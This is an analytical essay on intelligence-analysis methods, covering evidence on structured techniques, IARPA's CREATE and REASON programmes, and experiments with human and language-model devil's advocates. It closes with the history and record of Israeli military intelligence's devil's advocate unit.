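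Coulthart also reviewed the evidence on 12 techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong support for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Later trials did not support the finding on ACH. They fit better with Coulthart's more detailed findings, in which weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. This is a problem for ACH, which counts only the evidence against each hypothesis. A small experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same.

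The review and the experiment also found that people were less creative when they worked face to face. Psychologists had known this about brainstorming since at least the 1980s. Five people working alone usually produce more different ideas in total than five people talking together, partly because only one person in a meeting can speak at a time. An agency that wants more hypotheses should therefore have its analysts write down their ideas separately before they meet.

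### Can a technique correct too much?

In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued that most biases have an opposite, and that the designers of structured techniques had prepared for only one of the two. Suppose that events an analyst calls 80% likely happen 90% of the time, so the analyst is underconfident by 10 points. If a technique meant to curb overconfidence leads the analyst to say 70% instead, the error doubles. Similarly, an analyst who has learned to distrust a favourite explanation may abandon a correct one because of a single bad report. Agencies can't tell whether this is happening unless they measure errors in both directions, which they weren't doing.

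Chang and colleagues also suspected that breaking a hard judgment into smaller ones usually adds noise, making analysts less consistent, but they said that nobody had tested this. Many techniques do this on the assumption that the smaller judgments will be more consistent. Whether the final judgment is more consistent depends on how the analyst combines them. Averaging independent estimates cancels out some of the errors, but multiplying them can make disagreements larger. Suppose an attack requires four things to happen, and one analyst gives each a 70% chance, given the ones before it, while another says 90%. They differ by 20 points at each step, but their final answers, 24% and 66%, differ by 42.

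Many practitioners value the techniques but don't think they can replace expertise or intuition. They think the critics are measuring the wrong thing, because policymakers want insight into a situation. A technique can help by getting an analyst to notice something new or by letting colleagues see where they disagree. Artner and colleagues compare intelligence analysts to football scouts, who help a coach prepare for an opponent rather than predict the score. A reader who can see the assumptions behind a judgment can replace them and reach a different conclusion.

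This fairly describes what reports are for, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A scout who consistently overrates the opponent's defence will give the coach bad advice, even if nobody asks the scout to predict the score. The claims about insight and transparency also need evidence. Artner and colleagues list as an open question whether techniques lead analysts to hypotheses they would not otherwise have considered. Researchers could test this by asking independent experts whether analysts who used a technique found plausible explanations that others missed. To test transparency, they could plant an error in a report and see whether readers find it more often when the reasoning is laid out.

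### CREATE: reasoning together online

IARPA tried to settle some of these questions by funding and testing new methods. In January 2017 it launched Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE), a programme planned to last four and a half years. *Co-Arg* (2018) describes the programme's aim as combining structured techniques with crowdsourcing, in which many people contribute to one analysis. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* lists teams led by George Mason, Monash, Melbourne and Syracuse universities.

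The teams disagreed about how much structure people need. Users of George Mason's system, Co-Arg, built a diagram linking each piece of evidence, through intermediate claims, to a conclusion, and first had to learn the theory behind such diagrams. Users of Monash's system, BARD, built a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and the user states how likely each effect is given its causes. BARD's users worked in groups, following a version of the Delphi procedure.

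Melbourne's SWARM gave people much more freedom. It was an online platform, similar to a wiki, where a group could share evidence and arguments and develop a report together, led by those who knew most about the subject. Several members of the SWARM team also worked on *Better Together*. Syracuse's TRACE was a web application that supported people as they reasoned and wrote. In *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (2021), Jennifer Stromer-Galley and colleagues on the Syracuse team argued for support that analysts can adapt to the problem, rather than a fixed series of steps.

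A Bayesian network clearly helps when the arithmetic is difficult. It requires users to enter how common each possibility is, which most of the British analysts using ACH ignored. It can also stop people from counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, a report of blood supplies at border hospitals raised the chance of an attack from 10% to 47%. Suppose a second report says that the army has cancelled leave, which also happens before 80% of attacks and 10% of exercises. An analyst who treats the reports as independent will multiply the odds by eight again and get 88%. But if both actions always result from the same order, the second report adds nothing, and the chance is still 47%. In a network, the user would draw arrows from the order to both reports, and the software would account for the overlap.

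Kevin Korb and colleagues on the Monash team tested BARD in *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020). They randomly assigned 256 people to one of 25 teams using BARD or to a control group, in which 58 people worked alone with ordinary office software. Over five weeks, participants worked on three problems that had correct answers and that the researchers had designed to tempt people into common errors in reasoning about probability. The average BARD team beat the average individual by between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the problem. If scores followed a bell curve, even the smaller figure would put the average BARD team ahead of about 92% of the people working alone.

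That effect is much larger than any in the ACH trials, but the experiment compared teams with individuals, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the software. Seven people sharing a document might also have beaten most individuals. An earlier experiment by the Monash team partly answers this question, since people who built networks alone did better than people without the software by about 0.8 standard deviations. Another limitation is that the researchers wrote problems that suit Bayesian networks. It is much less certain that BARD would help with a question such as why a foreign leader has changed policy, where the hard part is deciding what belongs in the diagram.

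Flexible support makes more sense for questions of that kind. Another problem with fixed procedures is that analysts may not follow them. In the British trial, most of the analysts departed from ACH's scoring rule. An agency can have software enforce the steps, as BARD does for the arithmetic, or it can drop the steps and try to improve what analysts already do. IARPA's next programme took the second approach.

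### REASON: comments on a draft

In January 2023 IARPA introduced Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON), a programme to develop AI that comments on analysts' drafts. Its manager, Steven Rieber, was a philosophy professor who joined the intelligence community after September 11 and trained analysts in structured techniques at ODNI. In DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, Rieber said that analysts often don't have time for these techniques. The programme's call for proposals, reprinted by the news site HSToday, gives the same reason for their being "not widely used." Coulthart's survey is a reason to doubt that lack of time is the explanation, or at least that it is the whole explanation.

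IARPA's *REASON* compares the planned software to a grammar checker. An analyst asks for comments on a draft, and the software suggests relevant evidence that the draft omits and points out strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. The analyst can use or ignore each suggestion. In Rieber's example, the software finds a report that contradicts the analyst's claim, and the analyst becomes less confident in the claim. Rieber thought commenting on reasoning would be harder than checking grammar, because no formal rules exist for reasoning about complex real-life issues.

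Lowering confidence is not always an improvement, for the reason Chang and colleagues gave, so it matters that REASON is also meant to find supporting evidence.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives Curveball as an example of what the programme should prevent. Curveball was the codename of a source who made up nearly all the American information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. But the official inquiry found that people had discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and that policymakers never heard about the signs of fabrication. Software that finds overlooked reports would help with only part of that problem, because analysts can ignore its comments too.

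### How IARPA planned to test REASON

In each round, an independent team was to test every system on about 25 problems for each of the programme's three tasks. IARPA explained many of the details in its 2023 answers to bidders.

For the first task, the software reads a draft and lists up to eight further pieces of evidence, best first. It searches a collection that includes at least 25 years of output from 20 or more news organisations. The testers look for evidence themselves, add anything good that the competing systems find, and work out the best possible list. They then score each system by how close it comes to that list. Relevance counts most, but a system gets less credit for repeating the same kind of evidence.

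IARPA left the exact formula for later, but the usual method is roughly to give the first item on the list full weight, the second 0.63 and the third 0.5. Suppose the draft is about a possible invasion, and the best list has three equally relevant items: one on troop movements, one on leaders' statements and one on a similar past crisis. That list scores 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13. Another system finds three relevant reports, but all are about troop movements. If each repetition halves the credit, its list scores 1 + (0.5 × 0.63) + (0.25 × 0.5) = 1.44, or 68% of the maximum. This is a sensible way to score evidence, because more reports of the same kind may add little.

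However, the test leaves out an important skill, which is identifying evidence missing from the collection that would strengthen or weaken a claim. One bidder, whose software could do this, asked whether it would count. IARPA replied that systems could cite only items in the collection. In the example of the neighbour's troops, a system that suggested asking about the hospitals would get no credit for it on this task.

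For the second task, the software identifies up to eight strengths and weaknesses in a draft's reasoning. The testers have their own list, but they don't penalise a system for finding a valid point they missed. IARPA said a good system must not mistake persuasive or well-written text for well-reasoned text. That is the right aim, but the people who grade the answers can make the same mistake.

The third task is to turn all this into comments that analysts can use. Raters judge whether the comments are correct, appropriate and clear. Each of the programme's two phases ends with what IARPA calls a final exam, in which people write or revise reports in a word processor with the software's help. Raters then grade the reports on six of the directive's standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy.

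The final exam is the most important part of the plan because it tests whether people write better reports, which good comments don't guarantee. It also measures accuracy, which the agencies' own grading leaves out. But it needs a comparison group, and one bidder doubted that the testers would have enough reports to compare the AI systems with such a group. IARPA said only that individuals, not teams, would write the reports, and that the test plan would give details.

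The bidder had good reason to worry. Even with perfect grading, a simple experiment needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Unreliable grades hide part of the difference, so the experiment needs more people. If a single rater's grades had a reliability of 0.4, as in the example above, it would need about 160 people per group with one rater per report, or about 96 with three. Recruiting that many working analysts would be difficult, so adding raters may be the easiest way to improve the test.

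No results from REASON appear to be public as of late 2026. IARPA accepted proposals until May 2023 and planned phases of 24 and 18 months, so the programme could not have finished on that schedule before November 2026. Some results may also stay secret, because the plan includes tests on classified material and even the developers are due to receive only unclassified summaries of those tests.

AI is now used beyond the role that IARPA gave it. Rieber said at the start that AI able to write high-quality intelligence reports was "still a long way off", and that such a system would have to be nearly perfect because mistakes could mislead national leaders. In August 2026, the magazine Reason reported that the CIA was already producing AI-generated reports for police forces (*The CIA is making AI-generated reports for local police*).

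## Devil's advocates in group experiments, human and AI

Unlike software that comments privately on one analyst's draft, a devil's advocate criticises a plan in front of the people who have to agree on it, so the criticism can change how they treat each other as well as what they decide. Management researchers and psychologists have studied devil's advocates in laboratories for more than fifty years, mostly with students. Their experiments suggest that groups with a devil's advocate often make better decisions than groups that talk until they agree. Researchers are less sure that someone who is only playing the part makes others think harder.

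### Two ways to organise an argument

Suppose a group of officials has to advise the defence minister on a neighbouring country's troops. They don't want to call up the reserves, because they assume that the neighbour is holding an exercise, that it would need weeks to turn the exercise into an attack, and that a call-up would provoke the neighbour. In a typical experiment on devil's advocacy, half of the group writes down a plan and its assumptions, and the other half criticises both. The planners revise and the critics respond again until both halves can accept the result.

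In dialectical inquiry, the other half must write a full counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. Here it would recommend mobilising, on the assumptions that the neighbour is preparing to attack, could do so within days, and would be deterred by a call-up. The two halves then debate, settle which assumptions they believe, and write a joint plan. The management researcher Richard Cosier saw the counter-plan as the fundamental difference between the methods. If criticism works just as well without a counter-plan, a group doesn't need to write one.

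Laboratory groups usually work on a business case, and judges grade their recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Comparison groups discuss the case until they reach a consensus, or receive an expert's recommendation that nobody criticises. Schweiger and Finger (1984) noted that much of the early research instead used a task in which people learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues, so "decision quality" meant the accuracy of the predictions rather than the opinion of judges. They also found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, which made them doubt that earlier experiments had tested either method properly.

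### Better plans, less agreement

In the 1980s, researchers argued over whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry worked better. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as finding that individuals who faced a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. That is good evidence for criticism, but it doesn't show what happens when the critic and the person criticised have to work together.

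Experiments with groups mostly point the same way. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations than consensus did. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches to Strategic Decision Making*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers. Both methods again beat consensus, with no difference between them. Managers who used either method said they had re-examined their own assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept their group's decision. Practice improved decisions under all three approaches and made the groups faster.

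Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared groups' recommendations with those of their individual members. Consensus groups did not produce significantly better recommendations than their average member would have produced alone, but groups with a devil's advocate did better than even their best member. If the result for consensus groups is typical, an organisation gains little by asking several able people to agree on a recommendation instead of asking one of them.

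*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or an uncriticised expert. Groups that communicated by computer considered more solutions than groups that met in person, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. They were happier with the process but not with the decision.

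Researchers still don't know whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry had produced the better assumptions. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counts 52 studies since 1969 and finds that case studies in real organisations support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. The case studies involve practising managers and real leaders, which the experiments usually lack. But a company that has used dialectical inquiry can't know what it would have decided without it, so the experiments are the better guide to whether either method improves decisions.

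The critic may be only part of the reason these techniques help. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that the techniques also give a discussion more structure. A group that has to write down its assumptions, listen to a reply and revise might do better even if the reply were friendly. Experimenters could test this by putting a comparison group through the same rounds of writing and revising with a helper in place of the critic.

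### Facts that only one member knows

Hidden-profile tasks have a correct answer, unlike business cases, where the results depend on the judges' taste. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, each described by ten good or bad points of about equal importance. They gave some of the points to all three students and divided the rest, so that each student had two points about each candidate that the others didn't.

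| | Candidates A, B and D (each) | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Points all three members know | 4 good | 1 good, 3 bad |
| Points only one member knows | 6 bad | 6 good |
| What each member sees beforehand | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| The full picture | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

C is clearly the best candidate, but looks like the worst to each member. When the researchers tested the materials on individual students, 87% of those who saw everything chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one member's share. A group can put all the facts together by talking, but usually doesn't. In the first such experiment, by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, 83% of groups found the best option when every member knew everything, but only 18% did when the facts were divided. People tend to dwell on the facts they share and repeat whatever supports their own choice.

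After the students had read the material, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked each of them to choose a candidate, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed. Of the 28 groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 chose C. Of the 46 groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong, 12 chose C. Of the 42 groups in which one member already preferred C, 26 chose C. All 19 groups that had the full information from the start chose C.

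So disagreement helped even when nobody had the right answer, although the difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members only told each other whom they preferred and mentioned no facts.

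These students held the opinions they defended. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested whether an assigned critic could also help. Groups with a devil's advocate made better choices than groups that talked freely. This evidence is valuable because the task did not depend on judges' opinions. But the groups with a devil's advocate also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the task. Waddell and colleagues warn that this could make the decision harder to carry out, and advise managers to use the technique only in teams already used to constructive criticism. De Dreu and Weingart likewise note that the benefits of disagreement quickly disappear when conflict becomes intense.

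Waddell and colleagues also suspect that the benefit would be smaller if the best option were better hidden. The pilot example shows why this is plausible. Suppose all three members prefer A, and one has to argue against it. The advocate mentions the two bad points nobody else knows. The others now see four good points and four bad ones, so A no longer looks attractive. But they still have no reason to choose C, and may switch to B. To find C, somebody has to ask everyone for the good points they know about the candidate nobody wants, and a critic of A has no particular reason to do that.

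### Throwing good money after bad

A devil's advocate might also help a group abandon a failing plan. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or invest more in it. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) first asked people to decide individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and in some groups assigned one member to play devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

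This suggests that the two kinds of dissent can support each other. A formal critic may give a member with private doubts an opening to express them, whereas in a group with no doubters the critic argues alone. Managers who appoint an advocate because everyone agrees may therefore be using the technique where it is weakest. Less escalation is not always better, though. An investor who sells whenever a share falls never escalates, but may lose money by selling too soon.

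### Does the critic have to mean it?

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before testing them. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In both, the dissenter used the same arguments whether or not the others thought the dissent was sincere.

In one experiment, groups of four people considered how much compensation an injured person should receive. They were separated by partitions and communicated only through computers. They could choose among eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" up to more than $525,000, and everyone favoured less than $150,000. Each person then saw messages that seemed to come from the other three but came from a computer program. In some groups, all three simulated members agreed with the participant. In others, one argued for a high award and was presented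 either as sincere or as playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted how many were the participant's own and how many paraphrased the case or other people's comments. They also recorded whether the thoughts supported the participant's first position or considered both sides. People who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in defence of their first position. Nemeth concludes that role-play can make people more convinced of their first position.

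That would be a serious drawback, but the comparison Nemeth reports shows only that role-play was worse than sincere dissent at getting people to consider the other side. Showing that it was worse than no dissent would require a comparison with the groups in which everyone agreed.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested whether it helps if the advocate believes the argument. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the researchers typed comments from a script. The accomplice appeared to be a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who really agreed with the majority, or one who really believed the assigned argument. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had discussed the problem with the sincere dissenter produced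 more and better solutions than those who had discussed it with any of the three advocates, and the kind of advocate made no difference.

The advocate who believed the argument differed from the sincere dissenter only in that somebody had asked her to argue. She used the same words, and everyone knew she held the same view. Nemeth argues that people treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade someone who is acting to change position, and because playing a part takes no courage.

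O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, still held that dissent should be authentic. But Nemeth allows at least one exception. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she told Ilaria Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital. After deciding on a purchase, its staff spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then have to answer questions about it. Nemeth called this "about as close as you could get" to authentic dissent. The exercise is still assigned, so perhaps being told to dissent is less of a problem than the little effort most devil's advocates make. This explanation fits the example, but no experiment supports it.

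An organisation can also invite critics who already disagree. The Catholic Church abolished its traditional devil's advocate in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it asked the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

### Why both sets of results can be true

Nemeth's results are compatible with those of the earlier experiments, since an assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere dissenter. Schweiger, Schwenk and Waddell compared devil's advocates with consensus, free discussion or an uncriticised expert, while Nemeth compared them with sincere dissenters.

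The measures also differ. Listing thoughts measures how people think, not how well they decide, and the injury case had no correct award. People may consider both sides and still choose badly, or think mainly of arguments for a low award and be right. The solutions to the management problem are closer to a measure of decision quality, but participants wrote them individually after the discussion and did not have to choose one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that reading a contrary opinion may have different effects from arguing it out in a group. The advocates in the business cases could answer the planners and attack the revised plan, while Nemeth's had to follow a script. The script was necessary to make the arguments identical, but it also kept the advocates from doing most of what a good critic does.

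For managers, the evidence fairly clearly favours hearing out someone who really disagrees over appointing a devil's advocate. If nobody disagrees, an assigned critic is probably better than none, though with some loss of goodwill. The experiments are too short to show what happens when people hear the same official critic for years, as Israeli intelligence officers have since 1973.

### Language models as critics

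A language model could take over the unpopular job of devil's advocate, since it has no place in the group to lose and can read everything the members write. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried this with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, the groups also saw a prediction from a separate AI program.

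The researchers had deliberately trained that program without data on Black defendants with few earlier offences. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others, so part of the group's task was to notice when to ignore it.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 argued either against the program's prediction or against the majority's first opinion. One version only posted three short criticisms at the start. The interactive version checked each new message for an argument about the defendant that supported the position it had to oppose. If it found one, it replied with a sentence or two questioning the reasoning.

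Only the interactive advocate that argued against the program made groups significantly more accurate, by 0.135 standard deviations. For answers that are either right or wrong, that is at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half a case out of eight. The evidence for even this small effect is weak, because the data were compatible with anything from almost no improvement (0.002) to twice as much (0.269). Even if none of the four versions worked, the chance of at least one passing the usual significance test by luck could have been almost one in five.

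The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of defendants the program had seen in training, not from those on whom it did worse than a coin toss. So the advocate did not clearly solve the problem the researchers had built into the experiment. The advocate that argued against the majority had no significant effect, but only 17 groups had its interactive version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

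The groups that made the most accurate decisions also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Similarly, the managers in the 1989 experiment made better decisions under criticism but accepted them less. A developer who chose among these advocates by users' ratings of teamwork would have rejected the only one that seemed to improve accuracy.

### Junior members and their messages

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) focused more on people who are afraid to disagree. They divided 48 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and gave them two decisions to discuss in an online chat, such as which employee to promote. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior an ambitious one. The seniors would also decide whether the junior received a bonus of 5,000 won, although in the end everyone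 was paid the same. For one of the two decisions, GPT-4o joined the chat and questioned the prevailing opinion about every eight messages.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI | Seniors without AI | Seniors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |

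Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly for juniors and seniors. The small rise in how safe people felt could be due to chance. One junior said that with the AI in the chat, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." That is a real benefit if it lasts, though one senior found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it. These results aren't evidence of better decisions, because no option was objectively correct and the only measure of the outcome was how satisfied people were with it.

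*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* reports another experiment, with 96 people in groups of the same kind. It tested an AI that made its own counterarguments and one that could also pass on the junior's. The junior sent the second AI a private message, which it paraphrased and posted as its own idea. This AI also kept making its own objections, so that the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior.

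The AI's own counterarguments again made people more satisfied, but the two experiments are so similar that they may share some participants, so this may not be independent confirmation. When the AI passed on juniors' messages anonymously, the juniors took part more but were less satisfied and felt less safe, even though anonymity is meant to make them feel safer. This may be because anonymity is hard to achieve in a group of four. If only one person has a motive to defend the ambitious candidate, the seniors can guess who made the argument, and the junior knows it. A junior may also find it unpleasant to watch the others dismiss an idea without being able to defend it openly.

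### Can an AI's objection be authentic?

Chiang and colleagues hoped that language models would avoid the weakness of human role-players by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints." But they instructed their model to oppose a position regardless of the evidence. They also made its role obvious by telling participants that it was a devil's advocate and using a red skull as its picture in the chat.

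Whether a language model believes anything is a difficult question, but it may matter less here than it seems. In Nemeth's experiments, the "authentic" dissenter was a computer program or an accomplice with a script, so the benefit came from what participants thought about the dissenter, not from any real conviction. An AI might therefore have the same effect on people who think it disagrees with them. But a company that ordered its model to object and then told users that the model disagreed would be deceiving them, and the effect would probably vanish once they found out.

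A more honest approach would be to have the AI study the evidence before it learns what the group thinks, and object only if it reaches a different conclusion. Its objection would then be evidence that the group is wrong. Suppose a group's decisions are wrong 30% of the time, and the AI objects to 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. An objection triples the odds that the group is wrong, from 3:7 to 9:7, which raises the probability from 30% to about 56%. If the AI objects to everything, an objection leaves the probability at 30%, and the group can judge the argument only on its merits. Neither Chiang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues compared an AI told to object with one that gave its own conclusion, so we don't know whether people would respond to the second kind of AI as they do to a sincere human dissenter.

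Nemeth thinks dissent gets its force partly from the risk the dissenter takes, and even a sincere AI would take no such risk. A junior who contradicts three seniors may lose a bonus, and the others know that, so they have some reason to think the junior is serious.

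## Israel's devil's advocate unit since 1973

Israeli military intelligence has employed official critics for about fifty years, far longer than any experiment on devil's advocacy has lasted. The critics have been right about some important questions and wrong about others, and they have rarely changed their colleagues' minds.

Israel created the unit because of a surprise attack on October 6, 1973, Yom Kippur, when Egypt and Syria invaded territory that Israel held. Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, had seen both armies massing. But its analysts believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could hit Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They therefore concluded that the troops were on exercise or afraid of an Israeli attack, so further reports of troops did not change their minds. American analysts reasoned similarly.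 In their bulletin on the day of the attack, they wrote that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria's president.

A state commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, investigated the failure. *The Devil's Advocate* (Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), a Hebrew history of the unit, traces three reforms to the war and the commission's findings. Aman gained a department to criticise its estimates, analysts gained a type of paper for recording dissent, and the intelligence agencies began to compete more with one another. People often call the department Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

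### What the critics may do

The unit works for the head of Aman and is separate from the much larger research division, which writes the estimates. Its papers can also go to ministers and commanders. Since 2008, the research division has had to reply in writing to each formal counter-paper from the unit and attend a discussion led by the head of Aman or of the division. The unit writes only a few counter-papers a year, along with many dozens of other papers. On its own, it can't rewrite an estimate or order anyone to act.

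The unit's best-known method is the full counter-argument. Sternberg and colleagues give an example that is now uncomfortable to read. If the research division says that Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, does not intend to start a round of fighting this summer, the unit argues that it does. The unit collects every fact and argument that supports this claim and leaves out the rest, as a lawyer would for a client.

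The unit also works in ways that leave more room for the critics' own opinions. It may study the same intelligence as the research division and give its own opinion, ask questions that nobody has asked, or list an estimate's strong and weak points. After the second Palestinian uprising began in 2000, for example, Aman's leaders held that Yasser Arafat had instigated it. Yossi Ben Ari spent about a month reading all the intelligence on the question, found no order from Arafat, and concluded that Aman's leaders were wrong.

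Critics need a clear claim to criticise, and estimates often don't contain one. Sternberg and colleagues give the example of an estimate that the likelihood of war has risen because of the risk of miscalculation. If war breaks out, the analysts can say they warned of it, and if it doesn't, they can say they never called it likely or that their warning prevented it. A counter-paper therefore has to open with a short statement of the prevailing view. This statement is useful even if the rest of the paper persuades nobody, because it gives the division a definite claim to defend.

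### Four cases

Yossi Baidatz, a former head of the research division, has called Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000 the unit's greatest success. Three of the unit's former officers, Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel, give the details in *Review Through Four Stories*, a chapter of the same book. They warn readers that they are telling their own side.

Israel had long occupied a strip of southern Lebanon, where Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group backed by Iran and Syria, kept killing Israeli soldiers. Aman predicted that if Israel left without Syria's agreement, Hezbollah would carry on and attack Israel itself. In a March 1998 paper, the unit predicted that such a withdrawal would instead significantly reduce attacks on Israel for at least the next few years. Aman's leaders discussed this paper and another one in 1999, and rejected both. The unit's papers were better received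 in the office of Ehud Barak, who became prime minister in 1999 and was already determined to withdraw. Israel left in May 2000, and attacks along the border fell. But Hezbollah later concentrated on one disputed area, and its seizure of two Israeli soldiers in 2006 led to a war.

The forecast was good, but the reasoning behind it is harder to grade. In the 1998 paper, Even argued that Hezbollah badly wanted Israel to leave and would not risk its victory by provoking a new invasion. Kashi, who took over the unit in November 1999, argued that Hezbollah wanted Israel to stay, because the occupation justified its weapons. They can't both have been right about what Hezbollah wanted, but both expected a quieter border, so scoring them on accuracy would give them equal credit.

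Kashi also warned correctly about a missile threat, but his warning had no effect. In 2003, while teaching naval intelligence officers, he asked them whether Hezbollah might have missiles that could hit Israeli ships. Iran made such missiles and gave Hezbollah nearly everything it asked for, and Hezbollah was unlikely to refuse them. Kashi then searched the files and found several reports that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles, some pointing to a long-range type called the C-802. He wrote to naval intelligence but got no answer. Officers there had drafted a reply arguing that Iran would never give such an advanced weapon to a terrorist group, but they did not send it. In July 2006 a missile hit the Israeli warship Hanit and killed four of the crew.

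The unit was wrong about Syria's nuclear reactor. In January 2006 an officer in the research division, whom Shmuel Even and colleagues call Major Y, suggested that Syria was building a reactor near Deir ez-Zor and recommended a search for suspicious buildings by the river. Analysts picked out the right building that July, but many colleagues still thought the idea was mad. In November the unit concluded that Syria was only doing secret research with possible nuclear uses. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007.

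Even so, the unit may have helped indirectly, in a way that counting its correct and incorrect forecasts would not show. Major Y was afraid of looking ridiculous, so he titled his paper "outside the box" and presented it as a kind of Ipcha Mistabra. He was serious about the idea, so this was authentic dissent, but the tradition of devil's advocacy gave him a safer way to express it.

The unit's record on the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, was more mixed. In August 2010, the unit wrote a counter-paper on Egypt at the request of Aman's head. The unit argued that Egypt's security establishment did not want President Hosni Mubarak to hand power to an heir, and that public anger was building and would give the generals a chance to take over. The research division never sent the required written reply, but one of its section heads invited the unit to speak in January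 2011, about a week before the revolution began. When the analysts there asked for the unit's real opinion, its members said that an orderly succession was still the most likely outcome, but that mass protest was a bigger danger than the division thought.

In June 2011, the research division judged that Syrian President Bashar al-Assad would probably fall, while the unit expected him to survive. Writing in 2023, Shmuel Even and colleagues noted that he had survived, but admitted that the unit's reasons were not all correct and that Russian and Iranian help mattered. Assad fell in December 2024. The division had predicted a new government dominated by Sunni Muslims in the "medium and long term", and one took power thirteen years after the forecast. Which forecast was right depends on the length of the "long term", which nobody had specified in 2011.

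### Competition as the measure of success

A head of the unit said in 2008 that its alternative view seldom proved right. Sternberg and colleagues think the unit should instead be judged by whether it "encourages competition over the interpretation", according to *Intelligence Supervision*, a 2024 review of their book for the Israeli research institute INSS. Analysts who expect a challenge are likely to examine their assumptions more carefully and explain them better to ministers.

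Shmuel Even and colleagues add that if a handful of critics were more accurate than the whole research division, Israel should replace the division with them. That is a good reply to anyone who expects the unit to be right most of the time. But they also argue that the unit costs so little that a few correct warnings would justify it. That argument makes accuracy matter again, because a correct warning is only worth something if it leads somebody to do something useful.

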